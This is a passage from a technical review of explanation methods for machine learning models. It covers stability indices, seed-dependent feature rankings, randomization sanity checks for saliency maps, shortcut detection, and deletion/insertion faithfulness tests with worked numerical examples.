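Adversarial training worsened relative output stability (ROS) on every dataset, although it made the maps more similar under noise. Smoothing reversed some of the decline, but networks trained without adversarial training still had the best ROS. The pattern was the same for Integrated Gradients. Bhusal and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which adversarial training makes maps sparser but reduces their output-side stability.

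Part of that trade-off may come from how ROS is calculated. ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores, and adversarial training is meant to make the class scores change less. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's class scores by 2 and its map by 40 percent, for a ratio of 0.2. If the same noise changes an adversarially trained network's scores by 0.5 and its map by 20 percent, the ratio is 0.4, which is twice as bad even though the map changed half as much.

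Dividing each pixel's change by its original score also raises ROS for sparse maps. If two pixels score 0.5 each and both change by 0.01, each changes by 2 percent. If they score 0.98 and 0.02, the same change is about 1 percent and 50 percent, so ROS is high because of a pixel that is nearly invisible on the heatmap.

Faithfulness was mostly preserved. For Integrated Gradients, adversarial training raised it from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. Smoothing then lowered it slightly on two of the three datasets, for example from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST. These scores compare different networks, and a network's output may fall faster because it is more sensitive to missing pixels, even if the map is no better at finding the important ones. The scores also don't show whether an ordinary network uses different evidence for a picture and its noisy copy. Removing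 the same region from both and comparing the drops in output would test this more directly.

The stable maps also came from less accurate networks, with adversarial training roughly doubling the error rate on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Yet when 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated gradient maps from these two datasets, they gave the smoothed networks an average of 3.14 out of 5 for "I trust the model's classification", compared with 2.02 for the ordinary ones. Clean maps evidently make people trust a network more, regardless of its accuracy.

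### A stability score for business data

Most automated decisions about customers use tables of data, which routinely contain small errors, such as a rounded income or a credit enquiry that arrives a month late. Văduva and colleagues propose a credibility index, CIES, that measures how stable an explanation is under such errors. They add random noise to each numerical feature in proportion to its value, recompute the explanation for each altered copy, and compare the new scores with the originals.

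Changes to the top features count most. The feature ranked first in the original explanation has a weight proportional to 1, the second to 1/2, the third to 1/3 and so on, with the weights $w_j$ scaled to add up to 1. The index is

$$\mathrm{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{average over copies of } \sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x')|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right).$$

Suppose three features score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If noise changes the scores to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the index is 0.81. If it changes them to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the index is 0.89, because the top feature kept its score. With equal weights, the index would be 0.80 in both cases. For 20 features, the top five carry 63.5 percent of the weight, compared with 25 percent under equal weights.

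Văduva and colleagues tested the index with four kinds of tree-based classifier on customer churn, credit risk and employee attrition data. They report that it distinguished stability better than the equal-weight version in all 24 configurations. They also found that adding synthetic examples of the rarer outcome to balance the classes, a common step before training, affected how stable the explanations were.

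The index's fixed range from 0 to 1 makes it easier to interpret than a Lipschitz constant, and Văduva and colleagues prove that a small Lipschitz constant guarantees a high index. However, the index measures the size of the scores, so it can miss a change in the top reason, which it was designed to detect. If the scores go from 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20 to 0.39, 0.41 and 0.20, the top reason changes, but the index is still about 0.96. The formula also ignores whether the prediction changed. If the noise changes an applicant's result from approval to refusal, a different explanation may be appropriate.

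### Explanations of retrained models

Retraining changes the model while the input stays fixed. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), Madhyastha and Jain trained text classifiers with different random seeds, keeping everything else the same, and compared the resulting attention weights, gradients and LIME explanations. They found that the seed could make the explanations inconsistent. Their remedy was to average a network's weights during training, which makes the models themselves vary less. They did not settle whether some inconsistency is unavoidable.

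*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint that three independent researchers released in May 2026, argues for an impossibility result that applies when features are strongly correlated. The result concerns a single feature ranking meant to apply to many models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what attribution scores can reveal about one model.

Suppose a lender trains the same kind of model from two seeds, and the two models are equally accurate. Model 1 gives income an importance of 0.40 and the debt-to-income ratio 0.30. Model 2 gives income 0.30 and the ratio 0.40. The lender wants one ranking that follows each model, is the same for both, and puts every pair of features in order. The proof that this is impossible is short:

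1. Since the ranking orders every pair, it puts either income or the ratio first. Suppose it puts income first.
2. Since it is the same for both models, it also puts income first for model 2.
3. Since it follows each model, it has to put the ratio first for model 2, which contradicts step 2.
4. Putting the ratio first leads to the same contradiction with model 1.

The argument needs only two models that disagree about which feature matters more. The proof is short enough that its logic was not in doubt, and the researchers also verified it with a proof-checking program. Whether the result applies depends on whether such pairs of models exist. They do if two features are exactly interchangeable in the data. Swapping the two inputs before they enter a model that favours one feature gives a new model that is just as accurate and favours the other.

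Real features are rarely interchangeable, so the researchers also measured how often rankings change. They took 77 public datasets, trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each from different seeds, and ranked each model's features by the average size of their Shapley values. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in the opposite order from the majority ranking in more than 10 percent of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the rest.

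The 68 percent figure is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair, not the share of rankings that are unreliable. The preprint calls it a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true disagreement rate is only just 10 percent. But chance can also raise the figure. A pair on which 5 percent of models disagree has a 7.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold. If there were 20 such pairs and they were independent, at least one would cross it 79 percent of the time. Large datasets have many more pairs than that, which may explain part of their higher rate.

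In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and retraining reversed their order of importance in about 48 percent of cases, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Two other measurements with a correlation of 0.82 changed order only 2 percent of the time, because one was clearly more important. In data from the lender Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable. Rankings therefore change when features are both correlated and similarly important.

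Some of the measured instability came from changes in the test data and from the explainer's own sampling. In the main breast cancer experiment, each seed also changed the split between training and test data, and 37 percent of all pairs were unstable. With the test data fixed, 23 percent were unstable. When the researchers explained one neural network 20 times with Kernel SHAP, 11 percent of pairs were unstable, compared with 87 percent across 20 networks, so most of the disagreement was between the networks.

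### Averaging over many models

The preprint's remedy gives up the requirement to order every pair. The method, called DASH, trains 25 or more models from different seeds, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie where the average difference is small compared with its uncertainty. The test for a tie is

$$Z = \frac{|\text{average difference in importance}|}{(\text{standard deviation of the difference})/\sqrt M},$$

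where $M$ is the number of models. Pairs with $Z$ below 1.96 count as tied.

According to the preprint's summary, averaging 25 models reduces reversals to below 1 percent, but some of its reported rates are higher. In one test on artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced reversals from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. For the perimeter and area measurements, averages of 25 models still reversed the order 29.8 percent of the time.

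The reported rate for that pair falls to zero at 50 models. However, the researchers trained only 50 models for this experiment, so there was only one possible 50-model average and nothing to compare it with. Their formula suggests that reducing reversals to 5 percent for this pair would take about 120 models. With 50 models, its $Z$ would be only about 1.1, which counts as a tie under their own test, although they treat the order as resolved.

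Training 25 copies of a model just to explain it is practical for small tables of data, where each copy takes seconds to train, but impractical for most people when the model is a large image network.

### Does someone with one model need retraining stability?

A bank that refuses a loan can argue that other models it might have trained are irrelevant because it used only one. Much of this argument is correct, according to the preprint's discussion. The theorem describes a collection of equally good models, and a fixed model has a fixed ranking. The theorem also concerns global importance, averaged over a whole dataset, while the applicant wants the reason for one decision.

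The researchers argue that explanations of single decisions must be, on average, at least as unstable as the global importance ranking, because averaging over many people removes noise. This does not always follow, because averaging can also remove real differences. Suppose income decides half of the applications and the debt ratio decides the other half. The two features have equal global importance, so retraining can easily reverse their ranking, yet each applicant might get the same reason from every model.

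The reasons given for single decisions can be unstable, though. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, researchers trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43 percent would have received a different main reason from at least one of the models. The bank's reply still holds for the reason it gives today, but it doesn't help if the bank retrains the model next quarter and gives the same applicant, with the same finances, a different reason. It also doesn't help a medical researcher who reads the ranking as a fact about a disease.

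If a deployed model relies on postcode, which can stand in for race, an auditor who examines that model can find this out. A retrained model might rely on income instead, but it was not used to refuse anyone a loan. The preprint therefore overstates the problem when it calls a single-model audit for discrimination a coin toss. That description applies only if the auditor draws a conclusion about every model the lender could have trained.

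Averaging across models can misrepresent the deployed one. Suppose the deployed model uses only income, while half of the other models use only the debt ratio. DASH would rank the two features as tied, and the preprint suggests telling applicants in such cases that they are jointly the main risk factors. The same model would again refuse an applicant who then reduced their debts without earning more.

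## Whether heatmaps depend on what the model has learned

If two networks trained from different seeds rely on much the same evidence, their heatmaps should be similar. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heatmap should differ from a trained network's. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

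The weight test starts with a heatmap drawn from the trained network. The tester replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and draws the map for the same picture again. They then randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left, comparing each new map with the original. In a variant, they randomize one layer at a time and leave the others trained.

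The label test compares maps from two networks of the same kind, one trained on the real labels and the other on shuffled labels, where a handwritten 7 may be labelled 2. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks until they matched more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, which a network can do only by memorising. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures. A map that stays the same across the two networks cannot explain how the pictures relate to their real labels.

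They compared maps using the structural similarity index and the Spearman rank correlation, calculated on both the signed scores and their absolute values. Unrelated maps score close to zero on all of these measures. When they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise, every average was within 0.001 of zero.

They ran the weight test on Inception v3, in 17 stages, and on small networks that classify digits and clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly. Guided backpropagation, the gradient variant that discards negative signals, hardly changed at any stage. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also hardly changed. On an X-ray of a child's hand, guided backpropagation gave almost identical maps for a network trained to estimate age from bones and for the same network with completely random weights.

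Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After several stages of randomization, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the absolute scores still correlated in rank with the original ones. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The label test gave similar results. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and Integrated Gradients still showed the digit's shape, although many scores had changed sign.

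### How an untrained network can produce a convincing map

Adebayo and colleagues trace part of the problem to convolution itself. Their example network slides one small filter over a picture, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. Take a row of eight pixels, four dark ones at 0.2 and four bright ones at 0.8, and an arbitrary filter that multiplies each pixel by −3 and adds its two neighbours. Inside the dark half the response is −0.2 and inside the bright half it is −0.8, so both become zero. Only the last dark pixel has a positive response, 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.4. The gradient along the row is therefore

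$$0,\quad 0,\quad 1,\quad -3,\quad 1,\quad 0,\quad 0,\quad 0 .$$

The map marks the boundary between dark and bright even though the filter is untrained. An ordinary edge detector does the same without any network. If a bird sits against a plain sky, most of the edges belong to it, so a viewer can easily take the outline as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

Integrated Gradients preserves the picture for a different reason. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. Suppose half of a picture is black and half is white, and two networks have unrelated random gradients. The rank correlation of their absolute scores is still about 0.86, because both maps rank all the black pixels last. If the scores keep their signs, the correlation is zero. Sundararajan and Taly made this point in a 2018 reply to the original test, and reported that Integrated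 Gradients passes if the tester keeps the signs. But many heatmaps show users only the absolute values, which fail the test.

### Does the verdict depend on the pictures?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the standard pictures make the test unfair. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map of the trained network should highlight it. A map of a random network may highlight it too, because nothing else is there. The two maps then agree even if the method responds to the weights.

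They describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which pictures the tester uses. Their correction averages the effect of training over all the tasks $t$ from which a picture $x$ could have come:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \bigl[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\bigr]\Pr(t \mid x) .$$

Here $S$ is the heatmap, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The original test is the special case with only natural tasks.

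Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which the correct map covers only part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both were 99 percent accurate. In another, they joined two small photographs, one from a group of classes that included espresso and one from a group that included baboons. The network had to name the object from the espresso group and was about 77 percent accurate.

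For a picture of an espresso and a baboon, guided backpropagation highlighted both objects when the network had random weights, and also when it had learned ordinary ImageNet classes but not this task. After the network was trained on the task, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, whereas an edge detector would have marked both objects in all three cases. Guided backpropagation can pass this test because the signals it keeps still travel back through the network's weights, and few of them reach an object that the network has learned to ignore.

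The evidence is example maps rather than measured correlations, but one clear case is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. Refuting that claim does not help a doctor looking at the hand X-ray, because the trained and random networks produced the same map for it. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that dependence on the weights may be too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones, since guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass the modified test.

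How much a heatmap changes when the model's weights are randomized depends on the network as well as the picture. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four gradient methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They judged by eye how much the maps changed under random weights and gave scores of up to 7. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation discards no negative signals there and behaves like the plain gradient. The scores are based on only 15 detections and subjective criteria, but they are a reason to repeat the test on the network in question instead of relying on a method's reputation.

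### When a faithful map should stay the same

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test ranked methods differently from tests that hide the highlighted evidence. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, did worse on the weight test than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. These methods did much better when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the fall in the output. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP, so they had an interest in the result, but they gave two reasons for it that others can check.

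One is that the test rewards noise. The structural similarity index of two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2} ,$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would have a covariance of about zero and therefore an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

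The other reason is that a network with random top layers still has its trained lower layers. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, Binder and colleagues' formula gives at most about a 3 percent chance that the weaker group contributes more to a neuron with random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized single layers of one such network, ResNet-34, the class scores remained correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should not have changed completely.

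Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to check whether random weights affect the map, not to rank the methods that pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, cites these shortcomings and uses the test as a complementary check.

Even a yes-or-no answer requires a threshold. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) reports a rank correlation for a steering network that falls from 1.00 to 0.44 partway through the test. It ends at 0.56, when every weight is random. The paper interprets this as substantial dependence on the trained weights and attributes the remaining correlation to the geometry of the input. But 0.56 is hard to judge without knowing how similar the maps of two random networks would be.

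*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks, includes that control. The researchers randomized all the weights with five different seeds and compared the resulting Integrated Gradients maps with each other and with the trained network's map. The random networks' maps were always more like each other than like the trained network's, so training had changed the map beyond what the input and architecture alone produce. The control would also detect a method that returned pure noise, because its maps would differ equally in both comparisons.

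Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights, which Sarpong and Commey call necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. Suppose every score in a gradient map is moved to a different pixel, using the same rearrangement each time. The new map changes whenever the gradient map does, so it passes equally well by rank correlation, but it marks the wrong pixels.

### How a 2026 study of crop disease used the test

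Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, trained a MobileNetV2 network that recognised 38 classes of healthy and diseased leaves with 99.4 percent accuracy. They then ran the weight test on 40 pictures of apple leaves and reported the average rank correlation with the original map.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| and the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
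| and the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| and four more | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| and another four | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

MobileNetV2 averages each of its last activation maps and multiplies the averages by the classifier's weights. Grad-CAM combines the maps in the same proportions, so its heatmap changes as soon as the classifier's weights are randomized. The activation maps themselves stay the same, which probably explains the remaining correlation of 0.39.

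Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails, which affects how they interpret its success at locating disease. Its highest-scoring pixel fell on diseased tissue in 62 percent of pictures, compared with 32 percent for Grad-CAM and about 16 percent by chance. This lead over Grad-CAM may not mean that SmoothGrad explains the classifier better, because diseased spots contrast strongly with the rest of the leaf, and a method that mainly follows colour and texture would find them too.

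The objections to the test apply here too. Each picture shows one leaf against a uniform background, the SmoothGrad maps are unsigned, and the study did not compare random networks with one another. The SmoothGrad figures are therefore a good reason for caution, but they don't prove that its maps are wrong.

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) claim more for the test in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*. They write that Grad-CAM, deletion and insertion scores, and a weight-randomization check together confirm that their network's predictions follow the signing hand. The randomization check tests only whether the maps depend on the network's weights, so it can't show that the predictions depend on the hand.

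### Training a network to use a known shortcut

Researchers can test a map more directly by training a network to rely on a feature they have chosen and checking whether the map marks it. Zhao and colleagues did this with traffic-sign networks that had a hidden trigger. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children before puberty. For other networks, they used a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background as the shortcut.

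They first checked whether each network had learned the shortcut by adding it to pictures the network had placed in other classes. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85 percent of these pictures moved to the shortcut's class. It counted as normal if the figure stayed below 10 percent for every shortcut and class.

The table gives the structural similarity between each method's map and an ideal map that marks only the tag. All the pictures contain the tag, but the normal networks do not use it.

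| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network used it, and guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 tests, did this best. But the maps also marked the tag when the network did not use it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better on the normal network than on the network that relied on the tag. So a highlighted tag is a reason to add or remove the tag and see whether the output changes, as the researchers did to check their networks.

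None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it. A heatmap can highlight the background but can't show that its blur is what matters.

Reliance on the tag is harder to detect when the user doesn't know what to look for. If none of the pictures they examine contains the tag, the map can't mark it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps of normal and tag-reliant networks on clean pictures. For hands, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, so a user would probably notice nothing, but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. They still conclude that the maps from those three methods would not reveal the tag. That may be right, since maps from two normal networks might differ just as much, but they did not include that comparison in their measure.

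They also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among participants who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad made them less confident, but they did not clearly reject the classifier. The SmoothGrad median was also 3 among participants who had been warned. The median fell to 2 only when participants had the warning and used a method that measures how much a network depends on concepts the user names in advance.

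In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that heatmaps contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. They also criticised the similarity measures. In one of their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of 1 for agreement with the ideal map.

Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second classifier. For each shortcut, they used pictures of simple shapes to train 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the second classifier to tell which kind of network a heatmap came from, and tested it on networks it had not encountered. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The classifier was right 80 percent of the time for a small square, 83 percent for a stripe and 72 percent for faint noise over the whole picture. On pictures from the shortcut's class that did not contain the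 shortcut, it was right 84, 90 and 86 percent of the time.

So the maps can differ systematically even when the shortcut is absent from the picture. But the second classifier learned to detect this difference from the heatmaps of 140 networks whose reliance on that shortcut was already known. Someone with a single network and no idea which shortcut it may have learned has no such examples to train on.

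## Testing faithfulness by removing the highlighted evidence

One way to test a heatmap is to remove the parts of a picture it ranks highest and see whether the network's confidence falls. This test requires only one network and no knowledge of which shortcuts it has learned. Petsiuk and colleagues based two scores on this idea in the 2018 paper that introduced RISE. Researchers have revised the test several times since, mainly because confidence can fall for more than one reason.

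### Deletion and insertion scores by hand

For the deletion score, the tester starts with the complete picture, removes its parts in order of rank, highest first, and records the classifier's output after each step. For the insertion score, the tester starts with a blank or blurred picture and restores the parts in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write each score as the average output over the $N$ steps:

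$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\bigl(x^{\text{del}}_k\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\bigl(x^{\text{ins}}_k\bigr) .$$

Here $x^{\text{del}}_k$ is the picture without its $k$ highest-ranked parts, and $x^{\text{ins}}_k$ contains only those parts. If the top parts matter to the classifier, its output falls early during deletion and rises early during insertion. A good map therefore has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

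Suppose a picture has four regions, the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9, and a heatmap ranks the regions A, B, C, D.

| Step | Regions left in deletion | Output | Regions restored in insertion | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D | 0.5 | A | 0.6 |
| 2 | C, D | 0.2 | A, B | 0.8 |
| 3 | D | 0.1 | A, B, C | 0.9 |
| 4 | none | 0.1 | A, B, C, D | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.225 | | 0.80 |

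A heatmap with the opposite ranking, D, C, B, A, has a deletion score of 0.60 and an insertion score of 0.425, so the original ranking does better on both. Both scores depend only on the order of the regions, so a map that gives A nearly all the credit scores the same as one that puts A barely ahead of B, as long as the two maps rank the regions in the same order.

Deletion tests whether the top-ranked regions are necessary for the classifier's prediction and insertion tests whether they are sufficient, so the two scores can disagree when a picture contains the same evidence twice. If either of two wheels is enough for the label "bicycle", removing the top-ranked wheel doesn't change the classifier's confidence, but restoring that wheel to a blank picture brings the confidence back.

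### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar picture

In this example the output fell only because evidence disappeared. In practice, the classifier may also react to the alteration itself, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned. Suppose the tester paints regions black and the classifier has never seen a black square. Removing A, B, C and D in that order might then give outputs of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the reverse order might give 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The deletion scores would now be 0.125 and 0.175.

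The original ranking's deletion score has fallen from 0.225 to 0.125, which seems like an improvement, although neither the map nor the classifier has changed. The opposite ranking's score has fallen even more, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.375 to 0.05. A low deletion score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless a random ranking scores much higher with the same replacement.

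Blurring the highlighted region can remove too little of the evidence. Blurred snow is still white, so a classifier that relies on a white background may keep its confidence. LIME has the same problem when it fills a patch of uniform colour with the patch's own mean, which leaves the patch almost unchanged.

### From RISE to ROAR and ROAD

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of unfamiliar pictures with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture, replaces the top fraction with a fixed value, and trains a new network on the altered pictures. Because the new network learned from altered pictures, unfamiliarity can no longer explain a loss of accuracy. If accuracy stays high, the removed pixels were not essential for the task. Several well-known attribution methods did little better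 than random rankings.

But ROAR tests a different network from the one that the heatmap explains. Suppose a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow. A faithful map marks the snow, so the tester removes it from every picture and retrains the network. If the new network learns the animals' faces instead and reaches the same accuracy, the faithful map gets a poor score. ROAR shows whether the data contain other evidence for the labels, which matters less to someone who wants to know what the original network used. It also takes a lot of computation, because comparing five methods at five removal levels requires 25 training runs.

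Retraining also lets information leak through the shape of the removed area. If a map traces each animal's outline, the tester paints those pixels grey, leaving a grey silhouette of the animal. The new network can learn to recognise the silhouette and stay accurate without the original pixels.

ROAD, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues introduced in 2022, goes back to testing the original network and makes the replacement harder to notice. Schinagl and colleagues describe its method as noisy linear imputation, where each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. In a single row, if two pixels are missing between values of 0.2 and 0.8, they become 0.4 and 0.6 before the noise is added, so no sharp edge reveals the shape of the removed area.

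ROAD fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, which works best when the gaps are small. A large gap becomes a smooth, slightly noisy patch that may be as unlike the classifier's training images as a grey patch. The neighbouring pixels can also restore the evidence the tester wanted to remove. If the map marks half of a snowfield, for example, ROAD fills that half with the colour of the rest.

### Four replacements on breast MRI scans

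Researchers can see most clearly how much the replacement matters when they change it and keep everything else fixed. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) did this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* for a classifier that labels single-breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They set aside 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing. The classifier is a vision transformer, which cuts each image slice into patches and uses attention to determine how much each patch draws on the others.

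The comparison covered seven explanation methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only the attention weights. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine those weights with gradients, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine gradients with the network's activations. Each test removed or restored patches in steps of 5 percent.

Two of the four replacements were fixed values that the study calls black and white. Black is 10 standard deviations below the average brightness and white is 10 above, both outside the range of any test scan. The third replacement was the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the rest of the network from using the patch instead of replacing it. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better.

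| Ranking | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats a random ranking by only 0.008, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead grows to 0.176. Grad-CAM's own score hardly differs between the two tests, so nearly all of the increase comes from the random ranking scoring worse under attention masking.

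The black scores are also suspiciously close to 1/3. If they measure confidence in each scan's true class, a classifier that gave the same three probabilities for every altered scan would average exactly 1/3 across the three classes. The results are therefore what we would expect if a few black patches, wherever they fall, make the classifier stop responding to the rest of the scan.

Poolpol and colleagues write that fixed-intensity replacement generally makes the methods perform like random masking. Their table supports this for black but not for white, where Grad-CAM beats random masking by 0.077. They also conclude that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the replacement. In deletion, however, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the first two places with every replacement, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The replacement had much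 more effect on whether any method clearly beat chance. GMAR's place is uncertain because the paper gives its deletion score under attention masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another.

This result is mixed for Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to judge faithfulness by degree. A tester who used only black patches would conclude that Grad-CAM is almost uninformative about this classifier, while one who used attention masking would conclude that it is quite informative. The second conclusion is better supported, because the black patches introduce values that no scan contains. But a wide gap between methods doesn't by itself prove that a test is right, and limiting a transformer to a few patches also gives it unfamiliar input.

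Which method does best also depends on the score. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, 0.637 against 0.505 for random. Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better in deletion when the researchers counted only the first 30 percent of patches, the part of the map a reader would notice.

The classifier was right on only 57 percent of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues reply that faithfulness concerns what a model does, so even a poor model can have faithful explanations. That is correct, but one classifier and 116 scans are a narrow basis for ranking explanation methods in general.

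### When one method knows the class and another does not

The study also found a confound in earlier comparisons. Grad-CAM draws a separate map for each class, such as "malignant", while last-layer Attention gives the same map for every class. Deletion scores track the classifier's confidence in one class, so they favour methods that draw a map for that specific class.

To measure this advantage, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. They used absolute gradients so that evidence for one class would not cancel evidence against another. The deletion scores below are for attention masking.

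| Method | Map for one class | Same map for all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Last-layer Attention | not available | 0.407 |
| Attention Rollout | not available | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM beats Last-layer Attention by 0.071 when it is given the class and loses by 0.068 when it is not. At least part of its lead therefore comes from the class information rather than from a better way of finding evidence, which a comparison of only the ordinary versions would not show.

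Averaging may also damage Grad-CAM's maps in other ways, and the researchers don't claim that theirs is the best way to remove class information. The advantage is legitimate if the user is asking about one class. A doctor who asks why the classifier chose "malignant" over "benign" needs a map that differs between the two.

### Explanations trained to score well

Researchers who accept deletion and insertion as measures of quality can also optimise them. Schinagl and colleagues train a second network, AHA, to draw heatmaps for a fixed classifier, minimising each map's deletion score and maximising its insertion score.

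The main obstacle is that ordinary training needs slopes, and a ranking has none. If A's score rises slightly but stays below B's, the order and both test scores remain the same. AHA therefore replaces the strict order with shares of each place:

1. It compares every region's score $a_i$ with evenly spaced target values $p_j$, one for each place in the ranking, using $-(a_i - p_j)^2$ as the measure of how well they match.
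2. It adds some random noise, divides by a temperature, and converts the results into shares, so that every region's shares add up to 1 and so do the shares of every place.
3. It adds up each region's shares of the first $k$ places, which gives the degree to which it removes that region at step $k$.

For example, two regions might have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, with target values of 1 and 0.5, a temperature of 0.1 and no noise. The higher-scoring region then gets about 82 percent of first place. If the scores are 0.76 and 0.74, the higher-scoring region gets only 52 percent, and the step that should remove one region removes about half of each. Small changes in the scores now change the outputs smoothly, so training can improve the map.

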